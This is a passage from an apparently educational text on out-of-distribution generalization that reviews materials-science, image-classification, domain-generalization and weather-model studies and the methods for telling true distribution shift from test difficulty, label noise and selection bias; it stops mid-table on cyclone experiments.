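Models did well on most of the tasks that were meant to be hard. When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time from the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks, and the much simpler XGBoost did so in 68%. Even without any element from the fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table, ALIGNN scored between 0.95 and 0.97. XGBoost also did well on a small data set of about 1,200 structures made only from the six elements from chromium to copper. It scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on the left-out element,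 compared with 0.93 on a random split.

LLM-Prop did worst in most of the leave-one-element-out tasks despite scoring well on the random split. Li and colleagues suspect that its text codes for elements, like one-hot codes, fail to show which elements are similar.

The structural tasks were even easier. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every space group and above 0.98 for 88% of them. Li and colleagues explain that crystals with different symmetry can be almost identical in structure, because a slight distortion turns a cubic lattice into another type. Removing all cubic crystals therefore leaves near copies of them in the training data. When they grouped crystals by overall structural similarity instead, ALIGNN and GMP still scored above 0.95 in every task except Heusler-like structures, where ALIGNN scored 0.86.

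The elements on which the models clearly failed were mostly nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The size of the remaining training set did not explain these failures. To look for a cause, Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first one's errors and measured which features the corrections relied on. For these three elements, the corrections relied mainly on chemical composition and much less on crystal structure, so the models had failed to transfer what they had learned about other elements' chemistry.

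Predictions could still be useful when R² was low. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values (0.7 for hydrogen compounds). It could therefore rank many of the materials, and a simple linear correction might remove much of the error.

### Where the test materials lay

Li and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two meanings of OOD. A test set is *statistically OOD* if at least one attribute has a different distribution than in training. It is *representationally OOD* if its members lie outside the region the training data occupies in the model's feature space. Every leave-one-group-out task is statistically OOD by construction, but not necessarily representationally OOD.

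They used UMAP to compress each model's features to two dimensions, then estimated the density of training materials at each test material. They counted a test material as uncovered if that density was below 0.001.

| Materials left out of training | Database | Share of them that the training data covered |
|---|---|---|
| Contain any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |
| Contain five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
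| Contain magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Contain oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Contain hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

Scores differed widely between covered and uncovered compounds within the same held-out group. R² was close to 0 for the uncovered oxygen compounds but above 0.9 for some of the covered ones. It was 0.8 for the covered hydrogen compounds. Magnesium looked easy overall, but scores were much lower for the 24% of its compounds that lay outside coverage than for the rest.

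The check doesn't use the true energies of the test materials, so these differences don't come from sorting the materials by error. But the exact percentages depend on the UMAP settings and the cut-off, and a two-dimensional map can't preserve every distance in the original features. Density also predicts error only on average, since some materials in dense regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones.

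### What more training data did

More training data reduced the error on covered test sets, as it normally does on ID data, but on uncovered ones it reduced the error only a little or increased it. In the Materials Project, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 fluorine-free materials made ALIGNN's poor predictions for fluorine compounds worse. In OQMD, increasing it from 10,000 to 1,000,000 hydrogen-free materials raised ALIGNN's average error on hydrogen compounds fivefold, although its ID error kept falling. The larger training set had strengthened a bias towards overestimating the energies of hydrogen compounds.

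Longer training had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues trained XGBoost without fluorine compounds, its error on those compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose, while its ID error kept falling.

These results bear on a 2023 claim that deep learning models gained an emergent ability to handle structures with five or more elements after training only on simpler ones. Li and colleagues reply that the training data already covered 92% of such structures. The error on these structures also fell steadily with more data, without the sudden improvement that people usually require of an emergent ability. It was lower than the error on in-distribution test data.

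The harm from extra data may depend partly on how Li and colleagues tuned the models. They chose each model's settings once, on a random sample of the whole database, and reused them for every task, because tuning separately for more than 700 tasks would have taken too much computation. The models might do better on hydrogen or fluorine with other settings. Li and colleagues say the cause of the hydrogen failure is still unknown.

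### Familiar objects in "unfamiliar" images

Research on OOD detection mostly defines novelty by category, so testers often treat one image collection as ID and another as OOD, and assume that categories with different names contain different things.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a suite of benchmarks for detection methods, removed images of ID categories from its OOD datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it removed 1,207 of the 10,000 test images in TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 categories. With CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-10, it removed 2,502. It also removed 1,305 images from Places365, a collection of scenes.

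The overlap is worse for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 categories include a large share of what people photograph. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of its common OOD test sets, ignoring unclear cases. It found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from a subset of Places365, 57.0% of those from Species (photographs of animals, plants and fungi), 25.6% from Textures and 20.2% from ImageNet-O. The lowest rate was 2.5%, for a selection of plants from iNaturalist. OpenOOD also used Species and ImageNet-O for its ImageNet benchmark, and Yang and colleagues had described both as carefully curated to exclude ID categories.

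Some of these errors come from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places365 and "hay" in ImageNet. Others depend on the individual picture, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a zebra in the texture category "striped". Comparing category names can catch only the errors that come from overlapping categories.

These errors lower the scores of good detectors. Researchers often report the false positive rate, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. If 59.5% of the images labeled OOD contain familiar objects, even a perfect detector would accept about 0.95 × 59.5% ≈ 57% of the images, and the benchmark would count them all as mistakes. A weak model that overlooks familiar objects in the background would get a better score.

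Much of the detectors' apparent failure on Species came from familiar images in the test set. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed these images from their sample, the false positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for a simple confidence-based detector and by 33.2 for a stronger method. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives contained an ImageNet object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 categories. They checked every image themselves and discarded it if an ImageNet object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They also had to decide what each ImageNet category covers. They kept northern elephant seals because they are not sea lions, but excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a category for orangutans. They conclude that a clean and difficult set must be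 checked by hand, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the problem that the set poses. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes NINCO as a reliable benchmark and lists a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images.

### Degrees of novelty

Checking by hand does not settle how different a category has to be to count as OOD. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scene classifier trained on Places365 that labels an ImageNet picture of an alp "mountain" and one of a mountain tent "campsite". Both pictures are OOD by the usual rule, yet most users would accept both labels. Recalcati and colleagues therefore sorted ImageNet's categories into ID, near OOD and far OOD by how close their meaning is to the Places365 categories.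 Detection methods ranked differently depending on the benchmark used.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that no sharp line separates ID from OOD images. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. They think researchers should measure how far an image is from the ID data instead of debating whether it is OOD.

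Their benchmark, IS-OOD, does this with features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A learned transformation splits each list of features into one half for meaning and another for style. In each half, the shift of a test image is its distance to the nearest ID image:

D(x) = min over ID images z of dist(x, z)

Long and colleagues divided the images of the much larger ImageNet-21K into 64 subsets, using eight levels of each kind of shift from ImageNet-1K. Images with a small shift in meaning include subspecies of familiar animals, and those with a large shift include objects such as gaskets.

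They ran eight detection methods on these subsets. For six of them, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest shift in meaning to the largest. A single overall score for such a method therefore depends heavily on how many images the test set contains at each level of shift in meaning. Differences in style mattered much less, and within ImageNet-21K they made most methods slightly worse. On generated images with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, greater differences in style made several methods more likely to flag an image.

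A graded scale still depends on the features used to build it. Two of the eight methods, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly responded to the levels of meaning, and Long and colleagues suggest that these methods may use low-level details that CLIP does not capture. The scale also can't determine how much novelty a test needs, because that depends on the claim the tester wants to make. For the sideways frames, the developers could report accuracy separately for frames near the training data and frames far from it.

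### Shortcuts that still work after the shift

A test set can be far from the training data and still leave a particular weakness untested. In the earlier example, brake lights nearly always accompany a blocked lane in the training data, so a model could learn to look for them and ignore the obstacle. If the frames of overturned lorries also show queues of braking cars, this *shortcut* will still give the right answer, and a high score won't show that the model recognizes a lorry on its side. Frames from empty roads at night would expose the weakness, because the shortcut fails when there are no brake lights to detect.

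Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a real case involving X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to use the tube as a sign of the disease. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) calls a benchmark *misspecified* if it is meant to test resistance to shortcuts but contains no shift that makes them harmful. According to an earlier abstract by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the link between shortcut and label reverses or becomes sufficiently weak outside the training distribution.

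The Stanford team's test for this uses many models. On many benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern that researchers call *accuracy on the line*. In the formal definition, there are constants a and ε such that for every model f

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, stretches the differences between accuracies close to 0 or 1. If a is positive and ε is small, the models lie close to a rising line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that this pattern disappears when a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts. A benchmark on which it persists therefore fails the test.

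A weak correlation between ID and OOD accuracy does not reliably show that the training data fails to cover a group, because the correlation can also disappear for other reasons. For example, it is close to zero when a test set consists of the images that models most often get wrong, perhaps because of bad labels.

Most of the leading data sets that the team audited from two popular suites, DomainBed and WILDS, failed. A follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found accuracy on the line in the full OOD sets of PACS, VLCS (objects from different image collections), Terra Incognita (animals in camera traps), Camelyon17 and CivilComments (toxic comments).

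*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as methods designed for OOD data. This may be because shortcuts learned in training still worked on the test domains, so methods that discourage shortcuts had little to gain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and that large pretrained models may already have learned from similar images.

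Reversing the link between colour and digit in Colored MNIST makes the shortcut harmful, but this also depends on the training data. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), accuracy was poor on a domain with a reversed link when every training domain had the original one. When the training data included another domain with a reversed link, the difference in accuracy between the worst and the typical domain was much smaller.

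A benchmark that fails as a whole may still contain a useful subset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and searched for OOD examples on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. In Terra Incognita, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 for all images from the held-out location but −0.77 for a subset of about 1,000 images (16%). Many of these images showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras. In a collection of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 for a subset with 77% of the images. In PACS, the subset with a clearly negative correlation contained at most 6% of the images.

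The search selects images by how models perform on them, so it could produce a reversal by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked the subsets on models not used in the search. Random subsets did not show the reversal. The reversal therefore holds for new models of the kinds they trained, but they did not confirm it on new images.

The driving model's developers probably can't train hundreds of models, but they can check a suspected shortcut by counting how often it gives the right answer in each set. If brake lights match the correct answer in 95% of the training frames and 93% of the frames of sideways lorries, the test can't distinguish a model that recognizes overturned lorries from one that looks for brake lights. This check requires little more than tagging the frames, but it works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

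## Does poor performance show that the test set has shifted?

Suppose the driving model gives the right answer for 95% of its validation frames and 70% of the 1,000 sideways frames. The 25-point gap doesn't prove that the sideways frames are out of distribution, because a score also depends on how hard the cases are, how they were chosen and how accurate their labels are. A good score doesn't rule out a shift either, because a model can do well on data that have shifted.

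### Low scores without unfamiliar cases

Some frames are hard for any model. If most of the sideways lorries are far away and in heavy rain, a model trained on thousands of overturned vehicles might still miss many of them.

Wrong labels can have the same effect. If a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy is *a* will score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

on a task with two possible answers. With a = 0.95 and e = 0.28, the score is about 70%. An error rate of 28% is high, but annotators might well disagree about whether a lorry lying half on the hard shoulder blocks the lane. Wrong labels explain a gap only if they are more common in the test set than in the validation set. In pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, for example, some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same animal label, including the empty ones. That lowers a model's score on familiar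 and unfamiliar cameras alike.

### Real shifts that cost little

The wildlife pictures come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets with shifts from real applications, such as new cameras, hospitals and countries. *WILDS* includes only data sets on which standard models did much worse after the shift, so it can't show how often real shifts lower accuracy. The paper also describes several data sets it left out because the drop was small or hard to establish.

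One of these was BDD100K, a set of pictures taken from cars. The model had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in each picture. After training on New York pictures, it scored 87.9% on other pictures from New York and 86.9% on pictures from California. In a second test, the training data mixed daytime and non-daytime pictures about equally. The model scored 87.1% on test pictures with the same mixture and 89.7% on non-daytime pictures alone.

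Other researchers had found that models did worse on non-daytime pictures when they had to draw boxes around objects or trace their outlines. Koh and colleagues suggest that noticing a car's tail lights in the dark is easier than drawing an accurate box around the car. The same change in the pictures can therefore cause a performance gap in one task but not in another.

If the size of a shift determined the drop in accuracy, we should be able to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled test data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for doing this, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD data sets. Some methods use the model's confidence, and others compare its predicted labels with the true labels in the validation data. Most did well on synthetic image corruptions, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

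### What to hold fixed in a comparison

Testers usually train one model on data from P_train and compare its score on held-out data from P_train with its score on data from P_test. Koh and colleagues call the first score a *train-to-train* result. Because the two scores come from different test cases, the gap between them combines the effect of unfamiliar data with any difference in difficulty.

They recommend keeping the test cases fixed and changing the training data. In a *test-to-test* comparison, the ID score comes from a second model trained on P_test and scored on other data from P_test. In a *mixed-to-test* comparison, the second model trains on a mixture of P_train and P_test. In all three comparisons, the OOD score comes from a model trained on P_train and scored on P_test.

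| Comparison | Training data for the ID score | Test data for the ID score | Held fixed | WILDS data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | P_train | P_train | The model | iWildCam (animals), Camelyon17 (tissue slides), Py150 (computer code) |
| Test-to-test | P_test | P_test | The test distribution | None |
| Mixed-to-test | P_train and P_test | P_test | The test distribution | RxRx1 (cells), GlobalWheat (wheat fields), FMoW (land use), PovertyMap (household wealth) |

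The variants used for the other three data sets don't keep the test cases fixed either. OGB-MolPCBA compares a split by molecular structure with a random split. CivilComments and Amazon compare a model's average accuracy with its accuracy on the groups or reviewers for whom it does badly.

Koh and colleagues ran both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test comparison on some data sets, with very different results. The FMoW scores in the table are accuracies in the region of the world where the model did worst.

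| Data set | Train-to-train: ID score, OOD score, gap | Mixed-to-test: ID score, OOD score, gap |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1%, 51.2%, 25.9 points | 63.3%, 49.6%, 13.7 points |
| FMoW | 58.3%, 32.3%, 26.0 points | 48.6%, 32.3%, 16.3 points |
| RxRx1 | 35.9%, 29.9%, 6.0 points | 39.8%, 29.9%, 9.9 points |

In GlobalWheat, a model has to find every ear of wheat in a picture of a field. The training pictures come from Europe and the test pictures from North America and Australia. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test pictures into the training set, removed other pictures to keep its size the same, and trained a second model on it. They then scored both models on the remaining half of the test pictures. Nearly half of the 25.9-point gap disappeared. The rest remained, which suggests that the North American and Australian pictures are harder even for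 a model that has trained on similar ones.

Results for individual places show why a low score is a poor guide to the effect of a shift. On one set of pictures from Maricopa in the United States, the model trained only on European pictures scored 16.0% and the model with mixed training scored 34.7%, a gap of 18.7 points. On a set from Kansas, the scores were 48.9% and 73.3%, a gap of 24.4 points. The European model scored much lower in Maricopa, but the shift lowered its score more in Kansas. Koh and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Maricopa pictures to strong contrast and to ears hidden under leaves. On pictures from Saskatoon in Canada, the European model scored 77.1%, only 1.2 points less than the model with mixed training. These sets contain 48 to 100 pictures each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

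RxRx1 shows the opposite problem. Models identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the shift comes from testing them on a new batch of experiments. The train-to-train test set contained slightly more of a rare cell type on which the models do badly. This lowered the ID score and made the effect of the shift look smaller than it was.

### When each comparison misleads

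Train-to-train is reasonable when there is good reason to think that both test sets are equally hard. iWildCam has pictures from 323 cameras, divided at random between training and test data, so neither group of cameras should be systematically harder. Its models scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. (The measure is macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight.)

Camelyon17 has slides from only five hospitals, and Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive. Accuracy falls from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 70.3% on the test hospital, a train-to-train gap of 22.9 points. As a check, they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the gap comes from the shift. But accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4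 points over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a tester who trains a single model could mistake an unlucky run for a large shift.

The test-to-test comparison removes differences in difficulty most directly, and can reveal a shift that the train-to-train comparison misses. In an experiment that Koh and colleagues left out of the main collection, a model learned to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics. It was right for 75.4% of new reviews in those categories and 75.2% of reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, so the train-to-train comparison shows almost no gap. But a model trained on clothing, shoes and jewellery reviews scored 83.0% on that category, so the shift lowered the first model's accuracy by nearly 8 points.

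The comparison can also show that the shift accounts for only part of a gap. In another experiment, models predicted where a protein called MAX binds to DNA. They scored 68.3 out of 100 on the cell types they were trained on and 45.0 on liver tissue. Models trained on liver data scored only 57.6 on liver. The liver samples came from a human donor and gave noisier measurements than many of the laboratory cell lines, so part of the 23-point gap came from the quality of the data.

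The main drawback of test-to-test is that a fair comparison needs as much training data from P_test as from P_train, and testers rarely have that much. With less, the ID model will be weaker than it should be and the gap will look too small. The comparison can also make the gap look too large. For another protein, JUND, models trained on a single cell type scored an average of 62.4 on that type, whereas models trained on several types scored 54.1 on those types. Koh and colleagues infer that either the network or its inputs were inadequate for learning several cell types at once. That weakness would widen a test-to-test gap even though the shift didn't cause it.

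Mixed-to-test avoids this, because the ID model also has to learn both kinds of data. It usually needs fewer examples from P_test than test-to-test. But if the ID model gets very few of those examples, or if learning both kinds of data makes it worse at each, the comparison will understate the effect of the shift.

### A control for the driving model

The driving model's developers can run a mixed-to-test comparison. They divide the sideways frames into two groups of about 500, keeping all the frames from each crash scene in the same group. They then train a control model on the first group and on ordinary frames, leaving out 500 ordinary frames to keep the total at 1,000,000. Finally, they test both models on the second group.

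Suppose the original model scores 70% on these frames, as it did on the full set, and the control model scores 93%. Both models are tested on the same frames with the same labels, so 23 points of the 25-point gap come from the shift. The other 2 points come from something else, such as slightly harder frames.

If the control had scored 72%, only 2 points would come from the shift, and with 500 frames a difference that small could easily be chance. The remaining 23 points would suggest that the frames are hard or that many of their labels are wrong. Before concluding that, the developers would have to check that 500 overturned vehicles among a million frames were enough for the control to learn from. They could train more controls with more such frames and see whether accuracy rises.

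A control score of 93% shows that the shift as a whole matters, but not which part of it matters. If the sideways pictures came from bystanders' phones, the control learned about phone pictures as well as overturned vehicles. A second control, trained on phone pictures of upright vehicles, would help separate the two. If it also scored 93% on the sideways frames, orientation would have contributed little to the failure.

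Consistent labelling mistakes are harder to detect this way than random ones. Suppose the annotators of the sideways frames marked every lorry on the hard shoulder as blocking the lane, while the annotators of the training frames did not. The control would learn the new rule and close the performance gap. The data sets differ, because this is a concept shift, but the original model may have classified the pictures correctly.

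The experiment also works if you remove cases from the training data instead of adding them, as weather researchers have done with strong cyclones.

### The puzzle of ImageNetV2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet to find out whether years of tuning models on the same test images had made the published scores too high. They tried to avoid any shift from the original test set, but the way they selected the images made the new one harder than they intended.

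Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected images from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals, and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who clicked on the ones that showed a given category. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share of them who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues also measured this for some of the original images. They then chose ten new images per category so that the selection frequencies of the new set matched those of the old one.

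Accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images, now known as ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original set. The accuracy of the model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance could not explain the drop, since sampling error with 10,000 images is about 1 point. Tuning on the old images also looked unlikely. If it had inflated the scores, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the relation between the two accuracies was close to a straight line:

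new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each one-point gain on the old set went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount. Their leading explanation was a difference in distribution, probably from small variations in how people had judged the images.

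Two other test sets from the same pool of candidates supported this. One contained only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original set. The other contained the images with the highest frequencies, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. They had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels. Across the three sets, changing only the selection rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

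### How noise in the selection made the images harder

Accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on ImageNetV2, even though selection frequency strongly affects accuracy and ImageNetV2 matches the original test set on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the measured frequencies. Only about ten workers saw each image, so its measured frequency is a rough estimate of its true frequency, which is the share of people who would click on the image if very many saw it.

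They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time, which is about one in 1,000. The selected coins have the same record as those in the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time from then on.

Images from Flickr resemble the fair coins. ImageNet's own images had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates included many poor ones. A new candidate with a high measured frequency is therefore more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet image with the same measurement. In Bayes' rule, with *s* for the true frequency and *ŝ* for the measured one,

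p(s | ŝ) ∝ p(s) · p(ŝ | s)

and p(s), the spread of true frequencies in the source, differs between the two sources.

Engstrom and colleagues calculate the effect in a simplified model. The true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr, and *n* workers see each image. After matching, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the new set follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With *n* = 10 and α = β = 2, the shares are about 71% and 29%. Adding workers reduces the bias but never removes it completely.

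Engstrom and colleagues then showed the images to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the earlier measurement by Recht and colleagues, ImageNetV2 had been slightly higher, at 73% compared with 71% for the original images. Because the new measurement screened workers more strictly, Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the 2019 data, using five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

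Finally, Engstrom and colleagues estimated what the gap would be if the true frequencies matched. The average gap was 11.7 ± 1.0 points, and reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new measurements reduced it to 5.7. Because these measurements were still noisy, they applied two corrections. The first, the standard jackknife technique, estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time, and reduced the gap to 4.6 points. The second, a statistical model of the true frequencies, reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. By the second estimate, selection frequency accounts for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions. The remaining gap, slightly less than a third of the original, could come from another difference in the images or from tuning on the old test set.

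ImageNetV2 is still a shifted data set, since its images have lower selection frequencies than the originals. But the correction shows that most of the 11.7-point drop came from images that people also found harder to match to their labels, so the full drop can't be used as evidence that classifiers fail on images of an unfamiliar kind.

### Test sets built from a model's mistakes

ImageNetV2's selection process accidentally produced a harder set of images. Some test builders deliberately select hard examples through *adversarial filtering*. They run a reference model on a pool of examples and keep only those it gets wrong.

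The best-known example is ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019). They collected images of 200 ImageNet categories, discarded those that ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified correctly, and checked the rest by hand, which left 7,500 images. ResNet-50's score on them is close to zero because of the filter, whatever the images show, so it can't be evidence of a shift. Yu and colleagues list ImageNet-A as an OOD data set with an "adversarial" shift.

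The driving model's developers could produce the same effect without collecting new frames. The model is wrong on 500 of its 10,000 validation frames. If they made a new test set from those 500, the model would score 0% on it, even though the frames come from the same pool as its training data. The new set is shifted, but only in how often each kind of frame occurs.

A second model will usually do better on such a set, even if it is no better overall. If it also scores 95% on the validation frames and shares 300 of the first model's mistakes, it will score 40% on the filtered set. If the developers had filtered with the second model instead, the first would have scored 40% and the second 0%. Comparisons that include the model used as the filter are therefore unfair to that model.

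When other models also do very badly, as they did on ImageNet-A, the filter has found weaknesses that the models share. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select the images, scored only about 2%. Such a set is useful for finding problems to fix, but the control experiment is still needed to determine whether the images are unfamiliar or merely difficult.

Filtering also concentrates wrong labels. If 1% of the 10,000 validation labels are wrong, a good model will be marked wrong on nearly all of those 100 images. Wrong labels would then make up almost a fifth of the filtered set, compared with 1% of the original. Checking by hand can remove them, but the remaining images would still be a fair sample only of the reference model's errors.

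### Splitting a drop into its parts

Retraining a large model can cost too much, and the tester sometimes has no access to the training process. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method that needs only the existing model and labelled samples from both distributions. It separates the effect of changed inputs from the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels.

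Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. R_P(x) is the model's average error on input *x* when the label follows P(y | x), and R_Q(x) is its average error when the label follows Q(y | x). The two can be compared only on inputs that occur in both distributions. The method therefore defines a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

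s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in error from P to Q then splits into three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Suppose the driving model's error is 5% on validation frames and 30% on the sideways set. On inputs common to both, its error is 9% with the labels of the ordinary frames and 11% with the labels of the sideways set. The first term is 9 − 5 = 4 points, and comes from harder frames that occur in training but are more common in the test set. The second is 11 − 9 = 2 points, and comes from similar frames being labelled differently, for example because of a different rule for lorries on the hard shoulder. The third is 30 − 11 = 19 points, and comes from frames that are rare or absent in training.

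The weights come from a domain classifier. If it is trained on equal numbers of validation and test frames, its output c(x) estimates the probability that frame *x* came from the test set. Weighting each validation frame by c(x) estimates E_S[R_P], and weighting each test frame by 1 − c(x) estimates E_S[R_Q]. Inaccurate probabilities make the division inaccurate too.

The method works best when the two sets overlap. If almost every sideways frame looks obviously different from ordinary traffic, c(x) will be near 1 for those frames, and the estimate of E_S[R_Q] will depend on a handful of frames. Cai and colleagues applied the method to employment predictions from census data and to satellite images, where new data resemble old data more closely.

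The 19 points in the third term don't prove that unfamiliarity caused the errors, because frames that are rare in training may also be hard, like the wheat in Maricopa. Training a control model on some of those frames can separate the two causes.

### Should the data or the model's failures define OOD?

Some researchers would avoid the problem of attribution by defining the unsafe region directly through the model's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes the strongest case for this. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that it answers correctly,

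D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where f is the model and Ω gives the right answer, and calls everything else *out of model scope*.

One argument for this view is that the boundary of the training distribution is vague. In the paper, brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps lowers a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. Nothing in the images shows at which step they become OOD. The paper also cites a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in data with very many dimensions, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images. It is much easier to tell whether an answer is wrong, as long as the correct label is known.

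The other, practical argument is that a car's monitor is meant to catch errors, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is only an indirect way to do that. The paper simulated a perfect OOD monitor in 54 combinations of data set and network. Even when the OOD images came from entirely new categories, which the network cannot label correctly, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of the cases. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones.

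The first argument for defining "OOD" by the data is that defining it by the model's failure is circular. If "OOD" means that the model fails, then "the model failed because the frames were OOD" explains nothing. A model could also never succeed at OOD generalization, because any frames it answered correctly would stop being OOD. If the developers trained a better network on the same million frames and it scored 93% on the overturned lorries, it would have generalized to unfamiliar cases by the data-based definition, but by the failure-based one, most of those cases would never have been OOD for it.

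A definition based on data also applies to test sets that have no labels yet. Yu and colleagues use such a definition and then ask how well a model will do on an unlabeled OOD test set. That question would make little sense if the model's score were part of the definition.

The failure-based definition is better for judging a monitor, the use the paper proposes. For a test set, the data-based definition is necessary despite its vague boundary, because only a difference established independently of the score can explain the score. The paper also mentions a compromise, which counts a set of images as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. This removes the vagueness, but the 500 validation frames that the driving model got wrong would then count as OOD.

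## What does removing cases and retraining show?

A control model can have more or fewer training cases than the original. Suppose the company that films crash sites for insurers has 5,000 frames of overturned vehicles in its training data. It could delete them, train a second model from scratch, and test both models on the 1,000 sideways frames. If the first model scores 94% and the second 71%, the missing training frames explain the difference, as long as the deletion changed nothing else that matters.

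*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) removes storms from the training data and retrains an AI weather model. This tests whether the model can extrapolate from weaker cyclones to forecast one stronger than any in its training data.

### Five versions of the weather record

They used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. They trained it on data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

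Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the sea-level air pressure at its centre, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. For every global snapshot from 1979 to 2015, they found the lowest pressure between 30°S and 30°N. A value below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to a tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the top three levels of the standard hurricane scale. They then made five training sets.

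| Name | What they removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
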